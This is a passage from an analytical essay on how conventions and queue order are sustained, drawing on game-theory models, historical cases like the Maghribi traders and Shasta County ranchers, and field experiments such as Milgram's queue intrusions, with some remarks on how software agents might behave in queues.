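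Ashery and colleagues then took populations that already agreed on a name and added agents that always used the other one. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Population | To overturn the weaker name, Q | To overturn the stronger name, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
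| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any push. Similar experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25 percent. Committed agents act like the mistakes in Young's model, except that they never stop, and here too some conventions were easier to overturn than others. In Young's money example that difference comes from the payoffs, but here it came from quirks of the models, so a designer could not have predicted it from the rules of the game. The thresholds are rough, since they rest on ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama 3.

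An agent in this game had nothing to gain by failing to match its partner, so the results show that models can form conventions, but not that they will follow a rule that leaves them worse off. Even here, Ashery and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent and gave up points to hurt it.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that agreement in behaviour can come from shared expectations, incentives or imitation. They had agents pay into a common pot and asked them privately what others typically paid and what they ought to pay. Over 20 rounds the agents' answers to both questions converged, but they agreed more closely about what was typical than about what was right.

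### Where self-enforcement ends

Keeping right protects a driver only if he might meet an oncoming car. If the chance of meeting one while he is on the left is *m*, he loses 100*m* on average by crossing over and gains 1 from the smoother surface. He therefore crosses whenever *m* is below 1 percent. On an empty road at night, where the chance is one in 500, his expected loss is only 0.2. It is even smaller if he can see headlights from far away and move back in time.

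The other driver would also lose 100 in a collision, so for the two of them together, crossing is worthwhile only if *m* is below 0.5 percent. When *m* is between 0.5 and 1 percent, a selfish driver crosses even though the combined expected harm exceeds the benefit.

A rule also stops being self-enforcing when someone can gain by breaking it while everyone else complies. Internet congestion control is an example. Under TCP, the protocol that has long carried most internet traffic, a computer sending data gradually speeds up until the network loses some of its packets. It treats the loss as a sign that the network is full and slows down, traditionally by half. This resembles a convention in that everyone does it and benefits, but a sender that refuses to slow down can take the capacity that the others give up.

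A sender can take more than its share of a link even while following the protocol exactly. Suppose ten computers share a link equally, with one connection each. If one opens four connections, it has four of the thirteen and gets about 31 percent of the capacity instead of 10 percent. The others drop to less than 8 percent each. Game theorists later studied both this tactic and outright refusal to slow down.

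For years, engineers generally believed that the internet stayed stable because senders behaved responsibly. Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002), in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, asked what would happen if each sender adjusted its congestion control to get as much data through as possible. With older software and simple routers, the resulting equilibria were reasonably efficient, because the software recovered slowly from losing several packets at once and an aggressive sender therefore hurt itself. Newer software could identify and resend exactly the missing packets, so losses hurt the sender less and the equilibria became very inefficient.

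Most senders have complied largely because compliance is the default. Congestion control is usually part of the operating system, and few people have the skill or the motive to change it, so their compliance is weak evidence about what an efficient agent would do if it could change the setting with almost no effort. Software makers can also change the defaults. Google's BBR, released in 2016, does not slow down at every lost packet, and its first version could crowd out senders using older algorithms on some links.

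Routers can once again give senders a reason to hold back. Akella and colleagues found that a very simple method, based on a scheme called CHOKe, was enough to restore efficiency in their model. In CHOKe, a crowded router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue, and drops both if they belong to the same connection. A connection that fills half the queue therefore loses packets far more often than one that fills a hundredth of it.

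A computer could still get round this by spreading its data over many connections. The engineer John Nagle had proposed a sturdier arrangement in the 1980s. The router keeps a separate queue for each computer and serves the queues in turn, so a computer that sends too much mainly delays itself.

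## How self-interest can keep a queue in order

People in a shop queue can refuse to let a greedy customer past. In *Cutting in Line*, Allon and Hanany (2012) worked out when people who care only about their own waiting costs would refuse and when they would let someone through. In their model, no manager steps in and nobody follows a rule for its own sake.

The model describes a group of people who all need the same service from time to time, such as the customers of a bank branch. A new arrival can join the back of the line or try to cut in. If he tries, he starts with the last person in line and works his way forward. Each person either lets him past or refuses, and he has to stop behind the first one who refuses.

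Some requests deserve priority under the *c*μ rule, because waiting harms the person more or because the request is short. Here "urgent" means either kind of request, and "ordinary" means the rest. Only the customer knows beforehand which kind he has. Other people can find out afterwards, for example when a "short question" takes ten minutes, or when they see a passenger who said he was about to miss his flight sitting in an airport restaurant.

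### When people meet only once

A person in line who lets someone go ahead of her waits longer and gets nothing in return. In the model she loses nothing by refusing, so she does best to refuse, whatever excuse he gives and whatever the others in line would do. Since everyone reasons this way, each new arrival ends up at the back and the clerk serves people in order of arrival.

Allon and Hanany's first theorem rules out any other equilibrium, because someone would always do better by behaving differently. Suppose one customer, Anna, would let people past. If somebody in the group tries to cut in, she would do better to refuse him. If nobody tries, a new arrival would do better to try, because he might find himself behind Anna.

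When people in a queue refuse to let others cut in, they lower *C*, the cost of following the rule. This makes the queue self-enforcing, because a shopper who wants to save ten minutes gives up nothing by waiting his turn if no one would let him past.

People already in line protect the order of arrival even when it wastes time. A man with a train to catch might gain more by going first than the people he passed would lose in total, but each of them would still refuse to let him through. Allon and Hanany think this describes overnight ticket lines, where people are unlikely to meet again. Sociologists have found that joining in order of arrival is the only accepted behaviour in these lines.

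### What a small cost of refusing does

The theorem depends on the assumption that refusing is free. In a real shop, an incumbent has to speak up to a stranger, who may argue. Allon and Hanany do not analyze this case, but their model can easily be extended to include a cost of refusing. Suppose waiting costs each incumbent 30 cents a minute. The table shows what she would do at different costs of refusing, which are invented for illustration.

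| Cost of refusing | He needs 30 seconds (she loses 15 cents) | He needs 2 minutes (she loses 60 cents) | He needs 6 minutes (she loses $1.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 20 cents | Lets him past | Refuses | Refuses |
| $1 | Lets him past | Lets him past | Refuses |
| $2 | Lets him past | Lets him past | Lets him past |

Suppose the shopper needs two minutes, five people are in line, and each would pay $1 to avoid a confrontation. All five let him past and lose 60 cents each, or $3 in total. The last person in line could have prevented the whole loss by stopping him, but that would have cost her $1 and saved her only 60 cents. Refusing has become a costly punishment of the kind that Posner and Rasmusen found hard to obtain.

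People differ in how much they mind confrontation, and a single refusal stops the shopper. If each of the five people ahead of him has a one-in-five chance of not minding it at all, he gets past all of them about a third of the time. On average he passes 2.7 people, which saves him a little over five minutes, worth $1.61. Whether he tries then depends on how much he dislikes being turned down.

A 20-cent cost of refusing is useful because it leads incumbents to let in the customer who needs 30 seconds, whose gain is larger than everyone else's loss, and to refuse the others. But this works only if incumbents can tell how long a request will take, because otherwise every intruder will say that his is short.

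The theorem probably describes software agents better than it describes people. An agent that feels no embarrassment loses nothing by asking to go first, so it might as well ask every time. It also loses nothing by refusing, so it would never let anyone past. A line of only such agents would keep strict order if each could block the others. In a mixed line, the agents would get past the people who dislike confrontation and would never let them past in return.

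### How regulars can let urgent cases ahead

A group of regular customers can do better than strict order. Each of them will sometimes be in a hurry, so they could all gain from a rule that lets urgent cases go first. Allon and Hanany mention a paediatrician in Haifa who put up a sign asking patients to do this.

Under such a rule, a customer with an urgent request goes ahead of everyone with an ordinary request and stands behind the last urgent customer. A customer with an ordinary request goes to the back and lets urgent customers pass. This works like two lines, with the clerk serving the ordinary line only when the urgent one is empty.

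A customer with an ordinary request can pretend that it is urgent. In the model, once anyone has lied, the queue returns to strict order and everyone refuses to let anyone go ahead from then on. This threat is credible because each customer would refuse in a single encounter anyway, so nobody makes a sacrifice to carry it out. The group couldn't credibly threaten to serve people in random order or last come, first served, because people already in line would then have to let others past against their own interest.

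When urgent and ordinary requests take equally long on average, regulars can sustain the rule if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ [*c*_L/(*c*_H − *c*_L)] × 1/[α(1 − α)]

Here *c*_H is the cost of a minute's wait to someone with an urgent request, and *c*_L is the cost to someone with an ordinary one. The share of requests that are urgent is α (alpha). The discount factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how much the next visit counts compared with this one. If the only reason to discount the future is that a customer may never come back, δ is the chance that he will. All his later visits together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as one visit today.

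The condition compares what a liar gains today with what he loses on later visits. Suppose that *c*_H is 30 cents a minute, *c*_L is 10 cents a minute, and half of all requests are urgent. Suppose also that lying saves someone with an ordinary request ten minutes, which is worth $1 to him.

Compared with strict order, the rule shortens an urgent customer's wait by five minutes and lengthens an ordinary customer's by five, because reordering the line leaves the average wait unchanged. Five minutes are worth $1.50 to a customer when he is in a hurry and 50 cents when he isn't. Each situation comes up half the time, so the rule is worth 75 − 25 = 50 cents a visit to him. He therefore gains by lying unless he values his future visits at least as much as two visits today, which requires δ to be at least 2/3. This threshold doesn't depend on the ten-minute figure, since the gain and loss from lying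 are both proportional to it.

| Share of requests that are urgent | Value of the rule per visit | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50 cents | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10, or 9 in 10 | 18 cents | 0.85 |
| 1 in 100, or 99 in 100 | 2 cents | 0.98 |

Both kinds of request have to be common because a customer gains from the rule only when he is in a hurry and the people ahead of him are not. If one request in ten is urgent, he rarely needs priority, and if nine in ten are, he usually needs it but so does nearly everyone ahead of him. The difference in waiting costs also matters. If waiting were only 1.5 times as costly for urgent customers as for ordinary ones, δ would have to be at least 0.89 even if half of all requests were urgent.

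Customers who are too impatient for the full rule can sometimes sustain a weaker one, which allows cutting in only while the line is short. Lying then saves less time, so it is less tempting. Strict order is also an equilibrium, however patient people are, so patient regulars could settle on strict order or on a rule that allows cutting in, as drivers can settle on either side of the road.

A rule that suits regular customers may not suit anyone else. Alves studied a line where regulars cut in and let other regulars overtake them, while occasional customers get passed. This too is an equilibrium if the regulars are patient enough, even though everyone's time is equally valuable. The regulars accept being overtaken because they expect to overtake others later, but occasional customers have no such prospect.

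### When only the next person sees the lie

So far we have assumed that everyone in the group learns of a lie at once. In a bank, perhaps only the person directly behind the liar notices that the question he called short took ten minutes, and most of the bank's customers are not there. Economists had already studied a similar problem with the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when members know only what has happened to them. In his model, people play the prisoner's dilemma with a random partner each round. They don't recognise their partners and hear nothing about other pairs. Everyone begins by cooperating, but anyone who defects, or whose partner defects, then defects in every later round.

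One defection then leads to many. The first defector's partner starts defecting too, and each of them causes one more person to defect in the next round. By a rough calculation, half of a community of 1,000 would be defecting after about ten rounds, and half of a community of a million after about twenty. From then on, most of the people the first defector meets defect against him. If he is patient enough, this prospect deters him from defecting in the first place.

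The weak point is that victims have a reason to keep cooperating. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that someone whose partner defects in the first round will think that at most one other person is affected. By continuing to cooperate, he slows the spread of defection and enjoys a mostly cooperative community for longer. Kandori's result therefore requires that people lose a great deal by cooperating with a defector, and in a large community the loss would have to be implausibly large. A single mistake also ends cooperation for good.

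*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) dealt with both problems by making the punishment milder. In the simplest version, everyone sees a random number after each round, and certain numbers trigger an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. Ellison sets the odds of an amnesty so that the punishment only just deters people from defecting when everyone else is cooperating. Once a few people are defecting, one more makes less difference, so a victim would rather defect than keep cooperating to slow the spread. Cooperation also survives occasional mistakes, because an amnesty eventually restores it.

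Allon and Hanany apply the same idea to the queue. A customer who sees that someone ahead of her lied stops following the rule, so on later visits she pushes in and refuses to let anyone past. Anyone who catches her pushing in with an ordinary request starts doing the same. A public event, such as a new clerk's arrival or a sunny day, can serve as the amnesty.

This arrangement can fail when people are too patient or too impatient. In one example with ten customers, waiting costs $10 per unit of time for an urgent request and 20 cents for an ordinary one, and each period has a one-in-ten chance of an amnesty. Among the discount factors Allon and Hanany tried, the rule held at 0.6 but not at 0.5 or 0.7. When they lowered the urgent cost to $5, it held at 0.8 and 0.9 but not at 0.7 or 0.95.

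Impatient customers lie because they care too little about later visits. Very patient ones keep quiet about other people's lies because spreading the punishment would eventually bring strict order back for them too. If everyone in line can see the lie, the punishment spreads faster and the rule is easier to sustain.

A more serious problem arises if some people defect whatever happens. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) reviews the effect on anonymous communities. Suppose a community has 10,000 members and each has a 1 percent chance of being someone who always defects. There will be about 100 such people, but the number could easily be 90 or 110. If one more person starts to defect all the time, the others can hardly tell the difference, so their behaviour barely changes. That person therefore loses almost nothing by defecting, and the same is true of everyone else. In a large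 enough community, average payoffs fall close to what people would get if everyone defected, however patient they are.

Recognising people doesn't solve this if any two members seldom meet, because each person then learns too little about the others. According to Wolitzky, gossip can restore cooperation if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else. Heller and Mohlin found in *Observations on Cooperation* (2017) that people can also sustain cooperation in a range of settings if each sees a few of their partner's past actions, even when a small fraction of the population is committed to a fixed way of playing.

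### Traders and ranchers

The standard historical example of a group that shared such information is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They employed agents overseas to sell their goods, and an agent could easily have kept some of the money. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the merchants formed a coalition whose members told each other how agents behaved, so an agent who cheated one merchant would lose the business of all of them.

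Self-interest was enough reason for the merchants to take part. In Greif's model, a known cheat has less future business to lose than an honest agent, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore preferred to hire someone with a clean record. Refusing to hire a cheat is an informational sanction in Posner and Rasmusen's sense, because the person who applies it gains by doing so.

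In a review of one of Greif's later books, Faille describes a letter from the trader Sumhun ben Da'ud to his associate Joseph ben 'Awkel in Old Cairo. Joseph had failed to pay two of Sumhun's creditors, who were sending complaints about Sumhun around the Mediterranean. Sumhun wrote that his reputation was being ruined. The two men dealt as equals, and either could act as the other's agent, which Greif considers essential to the coalition.

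Historians disagree about how far the traders relied on reputation. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that the traders used courts to enforce agency agreements and that none of the examples shows an exclusive coalition. They accept that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. Greif (2012) replied to the criticism in *The Maghribi traders*. The case is therefore better evidence that merchants cared about their reputations than that reputation could replace the law.

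Better evidence comes from Shasta County in northern California, where Ellickson (1986) interviewed 73 landowners, officials and other specialists about stray cattle for *Of Coase & Cattle*. In most of the rural county, the law generally did not hold a rancher liable when his cattle wandered onto a neighbour's unfenced land, but almost everyone agreed that he was responsible for them. A neighbour who found a stray was expected to telephone the owner, who would apologise and fetch it. If fetching it at once was too much trouble, the neighbour might feed it for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, without asking for anything in return.

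Ellickson's explanation resembles Allon and Hanany's. Most residents expected to be on both sides of such incidents, since even people without cattle usually kept dogs that could stray. If everyone puts up with small losses, the losses roughly cancel out, and nobody has to spend time settling them.

Where they didn't cancel out, people kept a mental account that also covered other dealings, such as water supply and fence repairs. When cattle belonging to a rancher named Frank Ellis ate hay worth $300 to $500, the hay's owner turned down Ellis's offer to replace it. He preferred to have Ellis in his debt, partly because he thought this would give him some influence over Ellis later.

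Neighbours responded in stages to people who broke the norm. They began with gossip and other retaliation, then complained to county officials, then asked for compensation, and sued only as a last resort. Gossip usually worked because people valued their reputations, and some families had lived there for generations. It had less effect on Ellis, who seemed to care little what his neighbours thought. His herding eventually set off a political fight over whether to make cattle owners in the area liable for trespass.

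Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. The ranchers tended to justify the norm in moral terms, and one compared letting cattle graze on a neighbour's land to sitting down uninvited to a dinner someone's wife had cooked. Interviews like these can't show how many ranchers would have behaved the same way without the gossip and the mental accounts.

Ratings in online marketplaces are meant to do for strangers what gossip did in Shasta County. A cheated buyer can leave a bad rating, which warns later buyers. But as Wolitzky points out, a seller can often come back under another name, so no punishment can make him worse off than a newcomer. One remedy is to give newcomers worse terms until they have built up a record. This discourages sellers from changing names, but honest newcomers get the worse terms too.

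### Which conditions a software agent meets

The arrangements in this section depend on different conditions.

| Arrangement | Someone who can refuse | Repeated dealings | Recognisable identity | A chance of being on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order among strangers | Needed, and refusing must be cheap | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Letting urgent cases ahead, if everyone learns of a lie | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
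| Letting urgent cases ahead, if only the next person sees | Needed | Needed | Not needed if almost nobody always defects | Needed |
| Reputation among traders and ranchers | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helpful |

An anonymous software agent that books places online may meet none of these conditions. The people it overtakes usually can't see it, so only the website could refuse on their behalf. Its principal may use the same site every week, but if the agent opens a new account each time, nobody can connect one visit with the next, and it has no reputation to lose. In a large anonymous group it would have the same effect as the people who always defect, because no later punishment would be aimed at it or deter it.

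An agent's mix of urgent and ordinary requests depends on whom it works for. An agent that serves a single household will handle both, so its principal could benefit from a rule that lets urgent cases go first. But if people use an agent only when they are in a hurry, it never has an ordinary request, so it gives up nothing under such a rule and has no reason to let others go first in return.

An agent does have one advantage over a person in a bank queue, because its own time may be worth almost nothing. If its principal doesn't mind the delay either, *c*_L is close to zero. With *c*_L at 0.01, *c*_H at 3 and an equal mix of requests, the lowest discount factor that keeps the agent honest falls from 0.67 to about 0.01. Such an agent would gain so little by lying about an ordinary errand that even a slight interest in future visits would stop it from lying.

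This holds only if waiting is all the agent stands to lose. If it is trying to get the last place in a gym class and lets someone else go first, its principal loses the place, even if the wait would hardly have mattered.

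## Who objects to queue jumpers, and why strangers bother

Allon and Hanany assume that refusing a queue jumper has no downside, but in a real line somebody has to confront him. The psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students out to see how often people would do so. *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines* (1986), which he wrote with Liberty, Toledo and Wackenhut, covers 129 lines at railway ticket counters, betting shops and other places in New York.

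Dean, in *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, describes how each student walked up to the line, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, stepped in between the third and fourth person and faced forward. The student left as soon as anyone told them off, or after one minute if nobody did. Brintzenhofe (2023), in *Investigating Human Interaction through Mathematical Analysis*, mentions that some of the students felt sick just before they pushed in.

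### What happened in 129 lines

Milgram's team varied how many students pushed in (one or two) and how many team members were already standing directly behind the spot where they did so (none, one or two). These team members had joined the line in the ordinary way, and they said and did nothing when someone pushed in. This made six conditions, with 20 to 24 lines in each. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the share of people at each place in the line who objected in any way.

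| Intruders | Passive people behind them | Just ahead | First behind | Second behind | Third behind | Fourth behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 13% | (passive) | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | (passive) | (passive) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 22% | 87% | 44% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | (passive) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | (passive) | (passive) | 15% | 12% |

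Most reactions were mild. People took physical action in 10 percent of the lines, from a tap on the shoulder to pushing the intruder out. They objected aloud in 21 percent, and in 15 percent they stared, gave dirty looks or pointed to the end of the line. When one student pushed in and no passive people stood behind the student, somebody objected about half the time.

The first person behind a lone intruder was more than twice as likely to object as the second, and the third and fourth never did. Yet an intruder delays everybody behind him by the same amount, so people who cared only about their own time would have equal reason to object wherever they stood. Self-interest could still explain the pattern if one objection is enough and everyone expects it to come from the person nearest the intruder. Dean lists some of Milgram's own explanations for the silence: people who all face the same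 way find it hard to act as a group, anyone who steps out to protest could lose her place, and a fight would hold everybody up.

When two intruders cut in instead of one, doubling the delay, the share of people directly behind them who objected rose from 36 to 87 percent. Self-interest could also explain this increase, if many people would put up with one extra customer to avoid a confrontation but not with two.

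The comparison is imperfect, however, because the team used different places for different conditions. Brintzenhofe separates urgent lines, where a delay could have consequences, such as those for trains or bets, from lines for things like stamps and snow cones. By his count, 12 of the 22 lines with one intruder were urgent, compared with 19 of the 23 with two. This difference can't explain the whole increase, because even if all eight people who objected to a single intruder had been in urgent lines, the same rates would have produced objections in only 55 percent of the lines with two. The lines with two intruders were also longer, which may account for some of the rest.

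The effect of passive people in the line is harder to explain by self-interest. When one of them stood behind a lone intruder, the next person back objected 17 percent of the time, less than half as often as someone directly behind the intruder. That person lost just as much time and could see that the person in front was not going to act, so she had more reason to speak up. Brintzenhofe suggests that people take such silence as a sign that the newcomer may have permission. With two passive people in the way, nobody behind a lone intruder objected. A few people who never object can therefore reduce the number of objections by more than their own, because they also make the people behind them doubt that anything is wrong.

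### The same delay, a different reaction

People seem to object to how someone joins a queue, not only to the delay. Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc tested this in *Intrusions into Waiting Lines* (1992), partly with intrusions at Grand Central station in New York. Some intruders pushed in, while others acted like a friend of someone already in line, which many people accept as a reason to join. Brintzenhofe reports that 37 percent of people with nobody behind them objected to the intruder who pushed in and 10 percent to the apparent friend, although both delayed them equally.

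The team also looked at delays caused by the person providing the service, such as a bank teller who closes for a break. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reading Between the (Long) Lines* (1992), people generally didn't mind these much and attributed them to a business rule.

Self-interest could explain some of this. Complaining to a teller rarely brings her back, and someone who challenges a "friend" may end up arguing with two people. But self-interest seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 37 and 10 percent. People seem to consider whether the newcomer is entitled to the place, as well as how long he will take.

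People in a queue apparently weigh a queue jumper's reason only when the delay is large enough to matter. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a photocopier whether they could use it first. When the person asking had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a plain request, 94 percent agreed if she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent agreed if her only reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When she had 20 pages, 24 percent agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42 percent agreed if she said she was in a rush.

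Allon and Hanany describe a field experiment in which Felix Oberholzer-Gee offered people in line up to $10 to let a stranger in. More people agreed when the offer was higher, and a majority let the stranger in, but only a small minority took the money. A large offer probably showed that the stranger was in a real hurry. It would then be a believable claim to a high *c*, the waiting cost in the *c*μ rule, and people who accepted the claim let the stranger in without payment.

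Surveys of U2 fans tested more directly whether people object to intrusions that delay someone else. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked people waiting overnight for good places at concerts how they would react to various intrusions. Jarrett (2008) gives the details in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*. The 238 fans in Philadelphia said they would mind a stranger more than a friend whose place someone had saved. They also said they would be just as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead. A second survey, of 206 fans in Atlanta, found the same. In the first survey, fans' reactions did not depend on how near the front they were. In both surveys, dedicated fans expected to react more strongly than casual ones.

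Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco concluded that people care about the rule itself, but they did not rule out self-interest. If one person gets away with pushing in, others may follow, and the line could collapse before the doors open. A fan near the front would then lose a lot. Allon and Hanany see the finding as support for their model, in which customers punish a liar even when his lie didn't harm them.

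What the fans said also differs from what people did in Milgram's lines, where only 2 percent of those two places ahead of an intruder objected. They may not have noticed him, but some were probably annoyed and kept quiet. Someone planning to jump a queue has to worry mainly about objections, unless he also minds silent disapproval.

### Strangers who punish

Most theories of informal order depend on people knowing each other. Ellickson's ranchers in Shasta County could gossip about a careless neighbour for years, but gossiping about a stranger at a ticket counter would be pointless. Strangers keep order there anyway, and legal scholar David Fagundes examines why in *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line*.

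Fagundes explains how people behave in queues by strong reciprocity, an idea from experimental economics. Strong reciprocators cooperate with people who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when they lose something by it that they will never get back. He argues that many people are like this, which would explain why most people wait their turn provided others do too, and why those who don't wait can meet with anger far out of proportion to the minute or two they have taken.

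The two accounts make different predictions about the person just ahead of an intruder, who loses no time when someone cuts in behind them. A selfish person in that place would say nothing, but a strong reciprocator might object. In Milgram's lines, 23 percent of these people objected to one intruder and 22 percent objected to two. Their rate of objection was therefore almost the same with a second intruder, while the rate among people directly behind more than doubled.

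That pattern suggests that people act from both motives. Perhaps one person in five will defend the rule for its own sake if someone breaks it right next to them, and many more will defend their own time once they stand to lose enough of it. Each of those two figures represents only five people, and some of the five may also have feared that the next intruder would step in ahead of them. Even so, self-interest alone doesn't predict that someone who faces no delay will start an argument with a stranger.

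Strong reciprocity doesn't explain why the third and fourth people behind a lone intruder never objected. If a fifth of the population punishes violations regardless of the cost, some of the people in those positions must have been punishers. Either they thought objecting was someone else's job, or they couldn't tell what had happened.

People in some lines are also less anonymous than in the puzzle. Krawczyk and colleagues summarise a study by the psychologist Leon Mann of about 10,000 people who queued for football tickets in Melbourne in August 1967. Many of them had formed shifts, in which one person could hold up to four places while the others were away. Among the people Mann's team interviewed in places 10 to 100, 39 percent belonged to a shift and 46 percent had seen a hostile response to someone pushing in. Beyond place 210, the figures were 25 and 27 percent. People who keep each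 other's places overnight deal with each other to some extent, so *F*, the value of future dealings, may not be zero in such a line, though it is much closer to zero at a ticket counter.

### Why not leave it to someone else?

A well-known difficulty for strong reciprocity is that everyone behind a queue jumper benefits when somebody sends him away, but only the person who speaks up bears the burden of confronting him. Each would therefore prefer to leave it to the others, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Second-order free riders follow the rule but rely on others to enforce it, unlike first-order free riders such as the queue jumper, who break the rule while relying on others to follow it.

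The problem arises even when objecting is worthwhile for a single person. Suppose an intruder would cost each person behind him 60 cents' worth of waiting, objecting costs 20 cents, and one objection always works. If only one person stands behind him, she objects, because she saves 60 cents for 20. If there are more, she would rather save 60 cents for nothing. In the equilibrium where all *n* people behave alike, each must be indifferent between objecting and keeping quiet, so

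*q*^(*n* − 1) = *k*/*w*

Here *q* is the chance that any one of them stays silent, *k* is how much a person loses by objecting, and *w* is how much an objection saves each person. The left-hand side is the chance that nobody else objects.

| People behind the intruder | Chance that each objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 42% | 19% |
| 10 | 11% | 30% |

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. When more people are waiting behind the intruder, more people want him gone, but he is also more likely to keep his place.

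Schmitt and colleagues found the opposite at Grand Central. When the person directly behind an illegitimate intruder had two more people behind her, she objected 60 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when she was last in line. For the intruder who acted like a friend, the rate hardly changed (13 percent against 10). Perhaps she expected the people behind her to back her up, which would make objecting easier. In the Los Angeles Times, Leclerc suggested that the others put pressure on her: "You are the person expected to say something."

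If she is right, queuing involves what the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who don't punish violations. He tested the idea with computer simulations in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986).

Axelrod's model has 20 players, who differ in how bold they are about breaking a rule and how ready they are to punish others for it. When a player defects, that player gains 3 points and each of the other 19 loses 1. Anyone who sees the defection may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 and the defector loses 9. A single punishment therefore leaves the defector worse off than following the rule would have. After each round, the more successful strategies become more common, and a few players change at random.

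At first, punishment kept defection down. But players who left the punishing to others did slightly better than those who punished, so willingness to punish tended to die out, and defection returned. Axelrod next let players punish anyone who saw a defection and ignored it. As before, a punished player lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2, so ignoring a defection could now lose a player more than punishing it. In these runs, nearly all the players became willing to punish, and defection became rare.

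Punishing people who don't punish defectors seems only to move the problem up a level, since somebody has to take the trouble to do it. Axelrod avoided the regress by assuming that a player is as ready to punish these people as to punish defectors. That is plausible for someone who gets angry at both, but a calculating agent would make the two decisions separately and punish neither group.

The result is also fragile. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model for *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and could get the opposite outcome by running it for longer or slightly changing some of its parameters. Metanorms may well help explain why the person at the front of Leclerc's line felt obliged to speak, but the simulations don't show that a metanorm will sustain itself.

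### In the laboratory and on the street

Economists have measured how much people will pay to punish someone who did them no harm. In *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave one player 100 points, which he could share with a second player who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend some to punish the first. Each point she spent took three from him. His choice didn't affect her payoff, and the players were anonymous, so she had no selfish reason to spend anything.

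In the experiment, almost two thirds of the third parties spent points to punish players who gave away less than half of their 100 points, and they spent more the less a player gave. When a player kept everything, third parties spent about 14 points on average, which reduced his total by about 42. That left him with about 58 points, slightly more than the 50 he would have had if he had shared equally. In further experiments, people punished much more heavily when the violation had reduced their own payoff.

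In *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis looked for the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Their assistants broke two rules in the main subway station in Athens. Some stood on the left of an escalator and blocked people who wanted to walk up, and others dropped litter in front of passengers. The station was so busy that nobody could expect to benefit later from correcting a stranger. Passengers corrected about 19 percent of the escalator blockers and 4 percent of the litterers. Men were more likely than women to speak up, and the rule breaker's height and sex made no difference.

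People enforced the rule against littering less than the escalator rule, even though more of them knew it, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Self-interest could explain it, since a passenger who asks a blocker to move gets up the escalator sooner, while one who tells off a litterer risks an argument and gains nothing.

The 4 percent is therefore the closer comparison for Fehr and Fischbacher's third parties, almost two thirds of whom punished. Several differences between the settings probably contribute to this gap. In the laboratory, the player being punished could not answer back or follow the punisher outside. The punisher knew exactly what the player had done, had no excuse to consider, and had nothing else to do in the experiment, while a passenger in Athens had a train to catch. The laboratory result shows that many people are willing to punish a stranger when it is safe and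 easy, but in public it often isn't, and most of them then let the violation pass.

Suppose a stranger's comment is as unpleasant as the scene that the shopper with ten minutes to save would have paid $2 to avoid. The expected sanction in Athens was then about 38 cents for blocking the escalator and 8 cents for dropping litter. In a queue, objections are more common and do more harm, because the jumper may lose his new place. If every objection sends him to the back, the shopper loses his $3 saving as well as the $2. The table shows his expected gain from jumping, ignoring any guilt, at the objection rates Dean gives for three of Milgram's conditions.

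| Situation | Chance of an objection | Expected gain if a scene costs him $2 | Expected gain if he doesn't mind a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pushes in alone | About 50% | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| He pushes in alone, ahead of two passive people | 5% | $2.75 | $2.85 |
| He pushes in with a friend | 91% | −$1.55 | $0.27 |

A shopper who dislikes scenes would do best to wait once the chance of an objection reached 60 percent, and a lone jumper in New York faced a chance close to that. A shopper who didn't mind scenes would do better to jump unless an objection was certain.

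A queue jumper might do even better by ignoring objections. Milgram's students left when anyone told them to, but an efficient agent would have no reason to leave unless someone forced it to. People took physical action in only one line in ten, and sometimes that was just a tap on the shoulder. They might well have gone further with an intruder who refused to leave, but none of the students refused, so the experiment can't show how many people would have tried to force them out.

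## What people do when nobody can punish them

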